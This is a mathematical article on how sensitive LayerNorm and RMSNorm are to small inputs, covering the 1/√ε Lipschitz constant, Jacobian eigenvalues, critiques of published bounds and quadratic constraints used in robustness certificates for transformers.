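# Sensitivity of layer normalization and RMSNorm near the origin

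## What do LayerNorm and RMSNorm compute, and why does a proof care about very small inputs?

Layer normalization (LayerNorm) and root mean square normalization (RMSNorm) rescale activations, the vectors of numbers passed between parts of a neural network. Each operation divides a single vector by a measure of its size, so that large and small inputs produce outputs of about the same scale. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, apply one or the other in every block. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) introduced LayerNorm to shorten training. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) proposed RMSNorm as a substitute that needs less computation, and reported 7 to 64 per cent shorter running times at comparable quality on the models tested.

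When a vector is nearly zero, LayerNorm and RMSNorm divide it by a number close to zero, so a tiny change in the vector can cause a large change in the output. A proof about a network, such as a proof that no small change to its input can flip its answer, has to cover these vectors even if real text never produces them.

### The two layers, worked by hand

Let x be a vector of d numbers and ‖x‖ its Euclidean length. Its RMS size, ‖x‖/√d, is the typical magnitude of a coordinate. RMSNorm computes

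s(x) = √(‖x‖²/d + ε)

n(x) = x / s(x)

output = γ ⊙ n(x)

The stabilizer ε is a small positive constant that keeps the denominator s(x) away from zero. The learned scale γ holds one number per coordinate, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The middle line, without learned parameters, is the normalization map. LayerNorm first centres the vector, which means subtracting the mean of x from every coordinate, and at the end it adds a learned bias β:

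c = x − mean(x)

s(x) = √(‖c‖²/d + ε)

output = γ ⊙ c / s(x) + β

For x = (9, 3, 3, 1), with every γ equal to 1, β equal to 0 and ε = 0.00001, the squares sum to 100, so the mean square is 25 and the RMS size is 5. RMSNorm returns (1.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2). For LayerNorm, the mean is 4 and the centred vector is (5, −1, −1, −3), whose squares sum to 36. The mean square is 9, the denominator is 3, and the output is (1.67, −0.33, −0.33, −1). In both cases ε changes the result by less than one part in a million.

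Now shrink x and pass it through RMSNorm again.

| Input | RMS size of input | First coordinate of output | RMS size of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 5 | 1.800 | 1.000 |
| x / 100 | 0.05 | 1.796 | 0.998 |
| x / 1,000 | 0.005 | 1.521 | 0.845 |
| x / 10,000 | 0.0005 | 0.281 | 0.156 |
| x / 100,000 | 0.00005 | 0.028 | 0.016 |

Shrinking the input a hundredfold hardly changes the output. The output starts to shrink noticeably when the input's RMS gets down to about √ε, here 0.0032. Well below that, the output shrinks in proportion to the input, and the layer acts like multiplication by 1/√ε, about 316.

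For LayerNorm, "small" refers to the centred vector, so a vector far from the origin can still be small in this sense. The vector (100.001, 100, 100, 99.999) has an RMS size of 100, but only 0.0007 after centring. LayerNorm maps it to about (0.31, 0, 0, −0.31). Swapping the first and last coordinates changes the input by a distance of only 0.003, but it flips the sign of the output and moves it by 0.87. RMSNorm returns almost exactly (1, 1, 1, 1) both times. The sensitive region for LayerNorm is therefore a thin tube around the line of vectors whose coordinates are all equal, while for RMSNorm it is a small ball around zero.

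### What ε is in practice

The papers that introduced LayerNorm and RMSNorm have no ε in their formulas. Chiang, Cholak and Pillay (2023), in *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders*, note that every implementation they know of adds this small constant for numerical stability. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, includes ε when writing out the layers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The *LayerNorm* documentation for PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, gives a value for ε.

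| Definition | Denominator | ε |
|---|---|---|
| Ba and colleagues, LayerNorm | √variance | none |
| Zhang and Sennrich, RMSNorm | √(mean square) | none |
| Chiang and colleagues, LayerNorm | √(variance + ε) | no fixed value |
| Ataei, LayerNorm in GPT-2 | √(variance + ε) | no fixed value |
| PyTorch, LayerNorm | √(variance + ε) | 0.00001 by default |

A model's author can override the default ε, so a certificate has to take the value from the configuration of the model being certified. The critical input size is √ε, which is 0.0032 for ε = 10⁻⁵, 0.001 for 10⁻⁶ and one millionth for 10⁻¹². PyTorch's documentation describes ε as "a value added to the denominator", but the formula on the same page puts it under the square root. Read literally, the description would make the smallest possible denominator 0.00001 for ε = 10⁻⁵, about 316 times smaller than the true minimum.

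### Sensitivity and certificates

The Lipschitz constant of a function on a set of inputs is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs in that set. Some functions have none because this ratio is unbounded. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) gives the example of √|x|, whose slope grows without limit near zero. RMSNorm with ε = 0 has no Lipschitz constant either. In four dimensions it maps (h, 0, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 0, 0) and (−h, 0, 0, 0) to (−2, 0, 0, 0) for every positive h. Inputs at distance 2h therefore produce outputs at distance 4, and the ratio 2/h grows without limit as h shrinks. Chiang and colleagues point out that LayerNorm with ε = 0 has none for the same reason, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) also places the failure where the standard deviation goes to zero.

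The Jacobian gives the same information near a single point. It is the matrix of derivatives, whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. Its norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a small change, is the local gain at that point. On a convex set, one that contains the straight segment between any two of its points, the Lipschitz constant equals the largest local gain (more exactly, the supremum), because one can add up the derivative along the segment. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) states this for any connected open set, which is too general, because two points can be close together while every path between them inside the set is long. This matters here because the vectors above a given minimum size form a set with a hole in the middle, which is not convex.

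The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. For example, a matrix that stretches vectors by a factor of at most 2, a ReLU (the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, with constant 1) and a matrix that stretches by at most 3 give a network with constant at most 6. The bound can be loose. If one matrix doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse, the product of their constants is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the actual constant is 1.

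A certificate is a proof that a stated bound holds for every input in a stated set. Ataei calls a certificate sound if it never underestimates the worst case, and useful only to the extent that it doesn't overestimate it by much. Suppose the small network above outputs the margin by which its preferred answer beats the runner-up, and at some input that margin is 3. With a Lipschitz constant of at most 6, no change shorter than 0.5 can overturn the answer. Adding an RMSNorm layer with ε = 10⁻⁵ between the two matrices raises the product of the Lipschitz constants from 6 to about 1,900, and the certified distance falls to 0.0016. This happens even if every input of interest has an RMS size near 5 at the normalization layer, where the layer is about as sensitive as division by 5. Ataei concludes that a weak certificate therefore can't be distinguished from a fragile model.

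### Quadratic constraints

Multiplying constants layer by layer throws away a lot, and a sharper method describes each nonlinearity by inequalities. Take two inputs to a ReLU that differ by Δx, and let Δy be the difference of the outputs. Whatever the inputs, Δy·(Δx − Δy) ≥ 0. This is a quadratic constraint, a quadratic inequality that every input-output pair of the function satisfies. It is incremental, because it concerns differences between two pairs, and it is also a sector constraint, because it confines the ratio Δy/Δx to the range between two linear gains, 0 and 1. To prove a Lipschitz bound L, one looks for a number λ ≥ 0, the multiplier, such that

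L²·Δx² − Δy² − λ·Δy·(Δx − Δy) ≥ 0

for all numbers Δx and Δy, including pairs that no ReLU could produce. For real pairs the last product is non-negative, so L²·Δx² ≥ Δy² follows. With L = 1 and λ = 2 the left side is (Δx − Δy)², which is never negative, and the proof is complete.

For a whole network, the left side is a quadratic form in many variables, which is non-negative exactly when a certain symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Finding the multipliers that minimize L under this requirement is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization problem that general solvers can handle. Any multipliers that meet the requirement give a valid bound, so a solver that stops early still produces a proof, though the bound may be loose. The constraints can also loosen the bound because other functions satisfy them. For example, y = x/2 satisfies the ReLU inequality, so a proof that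 uses only that inequality must hold for both functions. For normalization layers, the quality of the bound depends on which inequalities one can write for the division and how many impossible pairs they allow.

### Where the layers sit

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by a vector. Every block contains two computations: attention A, which mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward network F, which treats each token separately. The block adds the output of each computation, the residual branch, to the vector that came in, which travels along the skip path. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, set out the two places for the normalization. In the original post-norm design the layer normalizes the sum:

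y = LN(x + A(x))

x′ = LN(y + F(y))

In the pre-norm design it normalizes only what enters the branch:

y = x + A(LN(x))

x′ = y + F(LN(y))

Here LN means either LayerNorm or RMSNorm, applied to each token separately. A pre-norm network also has a final normalization after its last block, because otherwise the accumulated sum would never be rescaled. Xiong and colleagues found that pre-norm models can train without the warmup at a tiny learning rate that post-norm models need. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), pre-norm is now the standard.

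### Why attention needs the division

For each token, standard dot-product attention scores every token by taking the dot product of linear images of the two vectors. Softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the tokens, up to another linear map. Kim and colleagues proved that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

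The argument is easiest to see with one-dimensional tokens. If the first token is 0, all its scores are 0, so its attention weights are uniform and its output is the mean of the tokens. Changing that token slightly shifts the weights towards tokens on one side, at a rate that depends on how far apart the tokens are. The derivative of the output with respect to that token is the variance of the tokens times a constant from the weight matrices, plus 1/N for N tokens. With tokens 0, 10 and −10 and the constant set to 1, the derivative is 67. With 0, 100 and −100, it is 6,667. The tokens can be arbitrarily far apart, so the derivative is unbounded.

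Bounding the inputs removes the problem, as Kim and colleagues also observe, but the resulting constant depends on the bound. Castin and colleagues worked out that dependence. If all n tokens lie in a ball of radius R, the Lipschitz constant of attention is at most C√n, where C depends on R and the weights. For sequences that are not too long, no bound that grows more slowly with n is possible. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) measures change by the worst single token instead of summing over tokens. Its bound has no factor for sequence length, but one of its terms grows with the square of the input size, as in the example above.

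Normalization confines its output to a ball of fixed radius. If x has mean square m, then n(x) has mean square m/(m + ε), which is always below 1. Emadi uses this to show that, for any input, the RMS size of LayerNorm's output is at most the largest absolute entry of γ plus the largest absolute entry of β. Chiang and colleagues show that the output stays bounded even with ε = 0, where the layer has no Lipschitz constant. In a pre-norm network, the input to every attention layer is therefore bounded. In a post-norm network, the first attention layer receives the raw token embeddings, and both Emadi and *Measure Neural Mappings* (2026) treat that layer separately.

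A certificate for normalization followed by attention needs a bound on both steps. Castin and colleagues remark that RMSNorm followed by attention equals projection onto the unit sphere followed by attention with different weights, and they propose to bound the combination by applying their attention result at R = 1. This covers attention on the sphere but not the projection, whose sensitivity is unbounded near the origin unless ε or a minimum input size limits it. Emadi's bound for a full layer includes both steps, multiplying the constant for attention on bounded inputs by a constant for LayerNorm, which is at most the largest entry of γ divided by √ε. With γ = 1, β = 0 and ε = 10⁻⁵, LayerNorm's output has an RMS size of at most 1 and its Lipschitz bound is 316, which is the largest factor in the product unless some other layer has a constant in the hundreds. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹² raises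 the Lipschitz bound to a million but does not change the bound on the output.

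## How large is the amplification, and where does the factor 1/√ε come from?

With ε = 10⁻⁵, RMSNorm multiplies very small vectors by about 316. Taking the derivative proves that no input produces a larger amplification, and also gives the exact gain at every other input, which is usually far smaller.

### The Jacobian of the normalization map

The denominator satisfies s² = ‖x‖²/d + ε. Raising the coordinate xⱼ therefore changes s at the rate

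∂s/∂xⱼ = xⱼ / (d·s)

Output i is xᵢ/s. Its derivative has one part from the numerator, present only when i = j, and one from the denominator:

∂nᵢ/∂xⱼ = δᵢⱼ/s − xᵢxⱼ/(d·s³)

Here δᵢⱼ is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. In matrix form, the Jacobian is

J(x) = (1/s) · (I − xxᵀ/(d·s²))

where I is the identity matrix and xxᵀ is the matrix with entry xᵢxⱼ in row i and column j.

For x = (9, 3, 3, 1), s is 5 to within 0.0001%. The first column of J is (0.038, −0.054, −0.054, −0.018). Raising the first coordinate by 0.1 therefore raises the first output by about 0.0038. It lowers the other three outputs because all four are divided by s, which has grown.

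We can find the gain by applying J to a vector v. Since xxᵀv = x(x·v), there are two cases.

- If v is perpendicular to x, the dot product is zero and Jv = v/s. There are d − 1 independent directions of this kind, the tangential ones.
- If v points along x, then xxᵀv = ‖x‖²v, and Jv = (1/s)·(1 − ‖x‖²/(d·s²))·v. Because ‖x‖²/d = s² − ε, the bracket equals ε/s², and Jv = (ε/s³)·v.

The eigenvalues of J are 1/s, repeated d − 1 times, and ε/s³, which occurs once. Since J is symmetric and its eigenvalues are positive, its norm is the largest eigenvalue. The radial eigenvalue, ε/s³, is 1/s times ε/s², and ε/s² never exceeds 1, so the local gain is exactly 1/s in two or more dimensions.

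At x = (9, 3, 3, 1), a step of length 0.316 along the perpendicular direction (1, −3, 0, 0) moves the output by 0.063, a fifth of the step's length. A step of the same length along x moves the output by about 0.000000025, because lengthening a vector barely changes its normalized version.

### Gain at each input size

The gain depends on x only through its RMS size. With ε = 10⁻⁵ the two eigenvalues are:

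| RMS size of x | Gain for tangential changes, 1/s | Gain for radial changes, ε/s³ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 316 | 316 |
| 0.001 | 302 | 274 |
| 0.01 | 95 | 8.7 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.00001 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.00000001 |

At the origin there is no radial direction, and J is I/√ε, which scales every direction equally. Once the RMS size reaches 0.1, the layer is almost identical to exact normalization, with a tangential gain of about one over the RMS size and a radial gain close to zero. An input of RMS size 1 is not amplified.

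The largest local gain is 1/√ε, at x = 0. Because the set of all vectors is convex, this is also the Lipschitz constant of the normalization map over all inputs. It is about 316 for ε = 10⁻⁵, 1,000 for 10⁻⁶ and a million for 10⁻¹². To see that no smaller constant works, take x and −x, both with RMS size r. Their outputs differ by 2x/√(r² + ε), so the ratio of output change to input change is 1/√(r² + ε), which approaches 1/√ε as r shrinks to 0. No two distinct inputs reach a ratio of exactly 1/√ε, because the segment between them passes through the origin at most once and the gain is lower everywhere else.

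The exponent one half follows from units. Under the square root, ε stands next to a squared activation, so √ε has the scale of an activation. Dividing the numerator and denominator of n(x) by √ε gives

n(x) = (x/√ε) / √(‖x/√ε‖²/d + 1)

This is the same map with ε set to 1, applied to x/√ε, so changing ε only rescales the input. The map with ε = 1 has Lipschitz constant 1, and the rescaling multiplies that constant by 1/√ε.

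With ε = 10⁻⁵, the amplification of 316 cannot hold for large input changes, because outputs always have an RMS size below 1 and any two therefore differ by less than 2. At the full gain, an input change of RMS size 0.0063 would change the output by 2. Moving straight through the origin from RMS size √ε on one side to √ε on the other is an input change of that size, but it changes the output by only 1.41, a ratio of 224. For an input change of RMS size 1, the ratio is always below 2. The Lipschitz constant is the slope at the steepest point, so it overstates the effect of large changes.

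### Where ε sits in the formula

Some formulas for the same operation place ε outside the root, which changes the constant from 1/√ε to 1/ε. For x/(‖x‖ + ε), the same steps give a tangential gain of 1/(‖x‖ + ε) and a radial gain of ε/(‖x‖ + ε)². Both peak at the origin, at 1/ε. For x/max(‖x‖, ε), every input shorter than ε is multiplied by 1/ε, so any two distinct points within the ball of radius ε attain the constant. Longer inputs go to the unit sphere with tangential gain 1/‖x‖ and radial gain zero. Replacing ‖x‖ by the RMS size in these two formulas enlarges the output by up to a factor of √d but leaves the constant at 1/ε.

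Another variant keeps ε under the root but adds it to the sum of squares, then rescales the result to RMS size 1. This is equivalent to replacing ε with ε/d in the standard formula, so the amplification constant grows with the dimension d. The last row of the table uses d = 768.

| Map | Lipschitz constant | ε = 10⁻⁵ | ε = 10⁻⁶ | ε = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/√(‖x‖²/d + ε) | 1/√ε | 316 | 1,000 | 10⁶ |
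| x/(‖x‖ + ε) | 1/ε | 100,000 | 10⁶ | 10¹² |
| x/max(‖x‖, ε) | 1/ε | 100,000 | 10⁶ | 10¹² |
| √d·x/√(‖x‖² + ε) | √(d/ε) | 8,764 | 27,713 | 2.8 × 10⁷ |

The ε in a configuration file therefore means little without the formula. A stabilizer of 10⁻⁶ added to the RMS allows as much amplification as one of 10⁻¹² under the root. If a verifier treats a standard ε, which is under the root, as an addition to the denominator, its bound is valid but loose. The opposite error is worse because it makes the bound too small, so a proof that relies on the bound is wrong.

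For the same maximum gain, adding the constant under the root also changes ordinary inputs less than adding it outside, because the map approaches exact normalization faster as the input grows. Let c be the smallest value the denominator can take. For an input ten times as large as c, the output is 9 per cent short of full size if c is added outside the root, but only 0.5 per cent short if c² is added under it.

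### What goes wrong when ε is zero

Without a stabilizer the map is √d·x/‖x‖. It is constant along every ray from the origin and takes a different value on each one, so it has no limit at the origin. With d = 4, for example, the output is (2, 0, 0, 0) as (h, 0, 0, 0) approaches zero with h > 0, but (0, 2, 0, 0) as (0, h, 0, 0) does. The non-zero points in any ball around zero, however small, map onto the entire sphere of possible outputs.

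This is a stronger failure than that of √|x|, which is continuous at zero. No choice of output at x = 0 makes exact normalization continuous there. Some code returns zero to avoid dividing zero by zero, but this still leaves a jump of RMS size 1 to every neighbouring input.

Rounding can make ε zero even when a model's configuration sets it to a positive value. The smallest positive number in 16-bit half precision is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so an ε of 10⁻¹² stored in that format becomes zero. A certificate for the formula with the configured ε would then not cover the computation the hardware performs.

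### LayerNorm measures size after centring

LayerNorm applies the normalization map to the centred vector c = x − mean(x). Centring is itself a matrix, P = I − 11ᵀ/d, where 1 is the vector of ones. By the chain rule, the Jacobian without learned parameters is J(c)·P, which simplifies to

(1/s) · (P − ccᵀ/(d·s²)), with s² = ‖c‖²/d + ε

The Jacobian of layer normalization has three different gains, depending on direction. The gain is zero along the vector of ones, because adding the same number to every coordinate does not change the output, a property that Emadi proves separately. It is ε/s³ along c and 1/s in the remaining d − 2 directions, which are perpendicular to both c and the vector of ones.

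The centring map P is an orthogonal projection and can't lengthen a vector, so centring does not increase the Lipschitz constant. In two or more dimensions the constant is again exactly 1/√ε. RMSNorm has this gain only at x = 0, while LayerNorm has it at every vector with equal coordinates, including (100, 100, 100, 100).

Centring the vector (100.001, 100, 100, 99.999) reduces its RMS size from 100 to 0.0007. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the local gain at this vector is 0.01 for RMSNorm and 309 for LayerNorm. In three or more dimensions, LayerNorm's gain exceeds 100 whenever the centred vector has an RMS size below 0.0095, whatever the mean. A lower bound on ‖x‖ therefore does not constrain LayerNorm's sensitivity. A proof needs a lower bound on the standard deviation of the coordinates.

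In two dimensions one can write the whole layer down. For x = (a, b), let u = (a − b)/2. The centred vector is (u, −u), its mean square is u², and LayerNorm returns

( u/√(u² + ε), −u/√(u² + ε) )

With ε = 0, layer normalization maps (a, b) to (1, −1) when a > b and to (−1, 1) when a < b, so its output jumps at a = b. A positive ε makes the transition continuous but still steep. For ε = 10⁻⁵, the input (5.01, 5) gives (0.845, −0.845) and (5, 5.01) gives (−0.845, 0.845), so an input change of length 0.014 moves the output by 2.39.

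In two dimensions, the centred vectors form a line, so there is no tangential direction and the gain is ε/s³ everywhere. It is 316 at a = b, 8.7 when a and b differ by 0.02, and 0.00001 when they differ by 2. Two-dimensional LayerNorm therefore has the same maximum gain as LayerNorm in higher dimensions, but is almost flat far from that maximum. In three or more dimensions, the output can also move along a circle or sphere, and the gain falls off only as 1/s.

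### ε as an extra coordinate

The stabilizer has an exact geometric meaning. Append to x one more coordinate with the constant value √(dε), and call the longer vector X. Its squared length is ‖x‖² + dε, which equals d·s². Projecting X radially onto the sphere of radius √d, with no stabilizer, gives

√d·X/‖X‖ = X/s

The first d coordinates of this vector are x/s, which is n(x). So the stabilized map applies exact normalization in d + 1 dimensions and then deletes the last coordinate.

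For d = 2, the inputs lie on a flat sheet at height √(2ε) above the centre of a sphere. Each point on the sheet moves along the straight line through the centre until it meets the sphere, then drops vertically onto the horizontal plane through the centre. Changing x moves X around the sheet, but X never reaches the centre, where projection onto the sphere is undefined. The closest it gets is directly above the centre, at x = 0. In general the height is √(dε), which is 0.088 for d = 768 and ε = 10⁻⁵.

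The picture gives both eigenvalues. Radial projection onto a sphere of radius √d stretches sideways movement by √d/‖X‖ = 1/s, and the vertical drop leaves its length unchanged. Outward movement along the sheet is also scaled by 1/s, but the line from the origin meets the sheet at an angle, which shortens the movement by a factor of √ε/s. The drop then shortens the resulting arc on the sphere by the same factor, so the radial eigenvalue is (1/s)·(ε/s²).

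The same construction works for LayerNorm with c in place of x. In both cases, ε acts like a minimum RMS of √ε built into the layer. Proving a larger minimum RMS for the actual activations can give an amplification bound smaller than 1/√ε.

### Which published bounds are tight

Lipschitz bounds for these layers from several papers differ by a factor of several hundred, even for the same layer. Emadi and Than (2025), in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*, bound LayerNorm in the Euclidean norm. Kim and colleagues bound it in the maximum norm, which measures a change by its largest coordinate. Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, treats a version with the stabilizer, written c here, outside the root. The table sets every γ to 1, d to 768 and, where it applies, ε to 10⁻⁵.

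| Bound | Norm | Published value | Actual constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emadi | Euclidean | 316 | 316 |
| Than, over all inputs | Euclidean | 316 | 316 |
| Nagler, stabilizer c outside the root | Euclidean | 4/c | 1/c |
| Kim and colleagues | maximum | 243,000 | between 1,800 and 2,400 |

Emadi includes the learned scale γ and obtains the bound max|γ|/√ε. For RMSNorm this would be exact, since the Jacobian at the origin is the diagonal matrix of γ divided by √ε. For LayerNorm, centring can make the true value smaller. At a constant vector, the Jacobian row for the largest |γ| has length max|γ|·√(1 − 1/d)/√ε, and a matrix norm is at least the length of any row, so the bound is at most 0.07 per cent too large for d = 768. In two dimensions, with γ = (1, 0), it is too large by a factor of 1.41. The constant is the same in Emadi's worst-token norm, because the factor √d cancels and LayerNorm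 acts on each token separately.

Than leaves out γ and β and bounds the gain at each input by 1/√(σ² + ε), where σ² is the variance of the coordinates. The proof writes the Jacobian as 1/√(σ² + ε) times a product of two matrices, each of norm at most 1. In three or more dimensions, the bound equals the true gain at every input. In two dimensions, it does so only when the coordinates are equal. For example, with ε = 10⁻⁵ and coordinates that differ by 0.02, the bound is 95 but the true gain is 8.7.

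Than argues mainly that normalization layers reduce a network's Lipschitz constant. The argument requires a variance above 1 at every layer, which depends on the network's inputs. The lemma defines its global constant through the minimum of √(σ² + ε) over all vectors, which is √ε. Over all inputs, a LayerNorm layer with the usual ε = 10⁻⁵ therefore multiplies the bound by 1/√ε ≈ 316 instead of reducing it.

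Than also covers group normalization, which splits the coordinates into groups and applies LayerNorm to each. Than adds up the groups' bounds, which overestimates the constant because groups share no inputs or outputs. The Jacobian is therefore block diagonal, and its norm is the largest block norm. With 32 groups and ε = 10⁻⁵, the sum is about 10,100, while the true constant is 316.

Nagler needs the bound to show that a transformer which reads a whole training set as its input depends only weakly on any single example. For centred vectors a and b, the proof adds and subtracts b/(‖a‖ + c) and applies the triangle inequality. Each piece is at most ‖a − b‖/c, which gives the constant 2/c. The constant 1/c would suffice, because the exact Jacobian has no eigenvalue above 1/c. Nagler then includes another factor of 2 for centring, which is unnecessary because centring is a projection and cannot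 lengthen the difference between two vectors. The proof uses the resulting 4/c twice, for two normalizations in succession, so these steps make the bound 16 times larger than necessary. Multiplying the steps out also gives a dependence on 1/c², but the stated theorem has 1/c.

Kim and colleagues bound the Jacobian's gain in the maximum norm by max|γ|·(d² − 2)/(d√ε), which they call loose. The gain of a matrix in this norm is the largest sum of absolute values along a row. Kim and colleagues split the Jacobian into a part from centring and a part from the changing denominator, and bound each separately. The centring part contributes 2(d − 1)/d, close to 2, to the factor (d² − 2)/d. The denominator part contributes d − 2, nearly all of the factor for d = 768.

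Much of the slack arises because the two worst cases occur at different inputs. The factor 1/s reaches 1/√ε only at constant vectors, where the denominator part is zero and the gain is about 632. The denominator part is largest when the centred vector has a mean square of 2ε, where 1/s is 58 per cent of its maximum.

The remaining looseness in the bound comes from the estimate of one ratio, the largest absolute coordinate of c times the sum of all absolute coordinates, divided by the sum of squares. Kim and colleagues bound this ratio by d − 2 and conjecture that its maximum is 2(d − 1)/d, which is less than 2. The conjecture fails in 16 dimensions for the vector with one coordinate equal to 1, five equal to 0.2 and ten equal to −0.2. These coordinates sum to zero, and the ratio is 4/1.6 = 2.5, above the conjectured maximum of 1.875. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives an upper bound of (√d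 + 1)/2, which this vector attains.

For d = 768 that bound is 14.4 instead of 766. Together with the worst mean square for the denominator part, it lowers the Lipschitz bound to about 2,400. The Lipschitz bound cannot be lowered much further, because the row sum is 1,800 at a vector of the same shape with an RMS size of 0.0045. One coordinate of that vector is 27 times as large in magnitude as each of the other 767. Those are equal in magnitude, with 370 positive and 397 negative. In the maximum norm, LayerNorm's constant therefore grows like √d rather than d. The Euclidean constant does not depend on d, so a proof that can use the Euclidean norm avoids this growth at the normalization layer.

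## Which quadratic constraints does division by the norm satisfy?

A Lipschitz constant limits only the length of an output change, while a quadratic constraint can also relate its direction to that of the input change. This relation is strong for normalization because n(x) is the gradient of a convex function.

### The convex function behind n(x)

Since ∂s/∂xⱼ = xⱼ/(d·s), the gradient of the function d·s(x) is x/s(x), which is n(x).

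The function d·s(x) is convex because it equals √d·√(‖x‖² + dε), which is √d times the length of the vector x with one extra coordinate fixed at √(dε). Length is a convex function, and fixing a coordinate keeps it convex. In one dimension, the graph of √(x² + ε) is a hyperbola, close to |x| far from zero and rounded at the bottom. The second derivatives of d·s(x) form the Jacobian of n(x), whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1/√ε, so the curvature is at most 1/√ε and reaches that value only at x = 0.

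LayerNorm has the same structure. Its convex function is d·s evaluated at the centred vector c, and the gradient is again n(c) because the coordinates of n(c) sum to zero. The learned scale γ breaks this structure, because the Jacobian of a gradient is symmetric and the Jacobian of γ ⊙ n(x) is symmetric at every x only if all entries of γ are equal. A proof should therefore treat γ as a diagonal matrix in the next linear map.

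### The incremental sector constraint

In 1977 Baillon and Haddad proved that if the gradient of a convex function has Lipschitz constant β, then its changes satisfy an inequality stronger than the Lipschitz bound. With β = 1/√ε, the theorem gives for any two inputs

⟨Δn, Δx⟩ ≥ √ε·‖Δn‖²

where Δx is the difference of the inputs, Δn the difference of the outputs, and the angle brackets denote the dot product. Bauschke and Combettes (2009), in *The Baillon-Haddad Theorem Revisited*, give a short proof for functions with continuous second derivatives, and it fits n(x) directly:

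1. The eigenvalues of √ε·J(x) lie between 0 and 1 at every x.
2. The eigenvalues of 2√ε·J(x) − I therefore lie between −1 and 1. This matrix is the Jacobian of the map 2√ε·n(x) − x, so that map has Lipschitz constant at most 1.
3. Hence ‖2√ε·Δn − Δx‖² ≤ ‖Δx‖². Expanding the left side and cancelling ‖Δx‖² leaves 4ε‖Δn‖² ≤ 4√ε⟨Δn, Δx⟩, which is the claim.

The Lipschitz bound alone confines Δn to a ball of radius ‖Δx‖/√ε around zero. The sector constraint confines it to a ball of half that radius centred at Δx/(2√ε), so the output change never makes an obtuse angle with the input change. As Bauschke and Combettes point out, the map from x to −x has Lipschitz constant 1 but violates the sector constraint for every non-zero Δx.

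A semidefinite program needs the constraint as a matrix. *Neural network training under semidefinite constraints* (2022) writes a general incremental constraint as a quadratic form in the stacked vector (Δx, Δn), with one block for each pair of parts. For RMSNorm, with a multiplier λ ≥ 0, the blocks are:

| | Δx | Δn |
|---|---|---|
| Δx | 0 | λI |
| Δn | λI | −2λ√ε·I |

The quadratic form is 2λ(⟨Δn, Δx⟩ − √ε‖Δn‖²), which is non-negative for every pair of inputs.

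*Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) states the same fact for any convex function with bounded curvature and applies it to softmax, which, like RMSNorm, acts on a whole vector at once. In the paper's terms, RMSNorm is slope-restricted in the sector [0, 1/√ε]. This is the smallest sector that holds for all inputs, because the radial gain tends to zero for large inputs and the gain at the origin is 1/√ε.

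Excluding small inputs lowers the upper end, but the proof above does not work unchanged because the remaining inputs do not form a convex set. Even the extended theorem in *An enhanced Baillon-Haddad theorem for convex functions on convex sets* (2019) requires a convex set.

### Constraints on a single input

A proof about the range of the output, rather than its sensitivity, needs inequalities that relate one input x to its own output n. Normalization satisfies many more of these than of the inequalities used for sensitivity, because x = s·n, where the divisor s ≥ √ε is the same for every coordinate.

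Take any positive semidefinite matrix Λ, meaning a symmetric matrix with vᵀΛv ≥ 0 for every v. Then

nᵀΛ(x − √ε·n) = (s − √ε)·nᵀΛn ≥ 0

Take any skew-symmetric matrix S, meaning Sᵀ = −S. Then nᵀSx = s·nᵀSn = 0, because vᵀSv is zero for every v. This equality holds for every S, so its multiplier needs no sign restriction. Finally, ‖n‖² = d·(1 − ε/s²) ≤ d. With a multiplier μ ≥ 0 for the last inequality, the three combine into

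2nᵀ(Λ + S)x − 2√ε·nᵀΛn + μ(d − ‖n‖²) ≥ 0

Appending an entry equal to 1 to the vector (x, n) lets a quadratic form include the constant μd, a technique Fazlyab and colleagues use throughout. For d = 768, Λ and S together have 589,824 free parameters.

The extra freedom in choosing Λ helps prove that a model's answer stays the same. Let c be a vector such that c·n is the margin between the preferred answer and the runner-up, with the learned scale already included in c. Choosing Λ = ccᵀ gives (c·n)(c·x − √ε·c·n) ≥ 0, so c·n and c·x never have opposite signs. A final RMSNorm therefore cannot flip an answer, however small its input is, and the proof can use c·x instead of c·n. Choosing Λ = I gives only ⟨n, x⟩ ≥ √ε‖n‖², which does not rule out opposite signs. LayerNorm, however, has a bias β that adds a constant to the margin and can change its sign.

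These constraints determine the direction of n but not its length. The equalities nᵀSx = 0 force n to be parallel to x, and the first inequality then gives n = x/κ for some κ ≥ √ε, or n = 0. For an input of RMS size 5, the constraints allow every output along x with an RMS size from 0 to 1, although the true output has an RMS size within a millionth of 1.

This family also appears in control theory, in problems where a signal passes through several identical copies of one unknown gain. *An Overview of Integral Quadratic Constraints for Delayed Nonlinear and Parameter-Varying Systems* (2015) allows matrix scalings in this setting because any matrix commutes with a multiple of the identity. *A Dynamic S-Procedure for Dynamic Uncertainties* (2022) adds a skew-symmetric equality term for a real gain. The gain in these problems does not depend on the signal, whereas the gain 1/s in RMSNorm changes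 from input to input. This difference matters only when a constraint involves two inputs.

### Matrix multipliers fail for differences

When the gain differs between the two inputs, the constraint ΔnᵀΛ(Δx − √ε·Δn) ≥ 0 is valid only if the matrix Λ is a multiple of the identity. If the gain were the same for both inputs, Δn would be a multiple of Δx and every Λ would remain valid.

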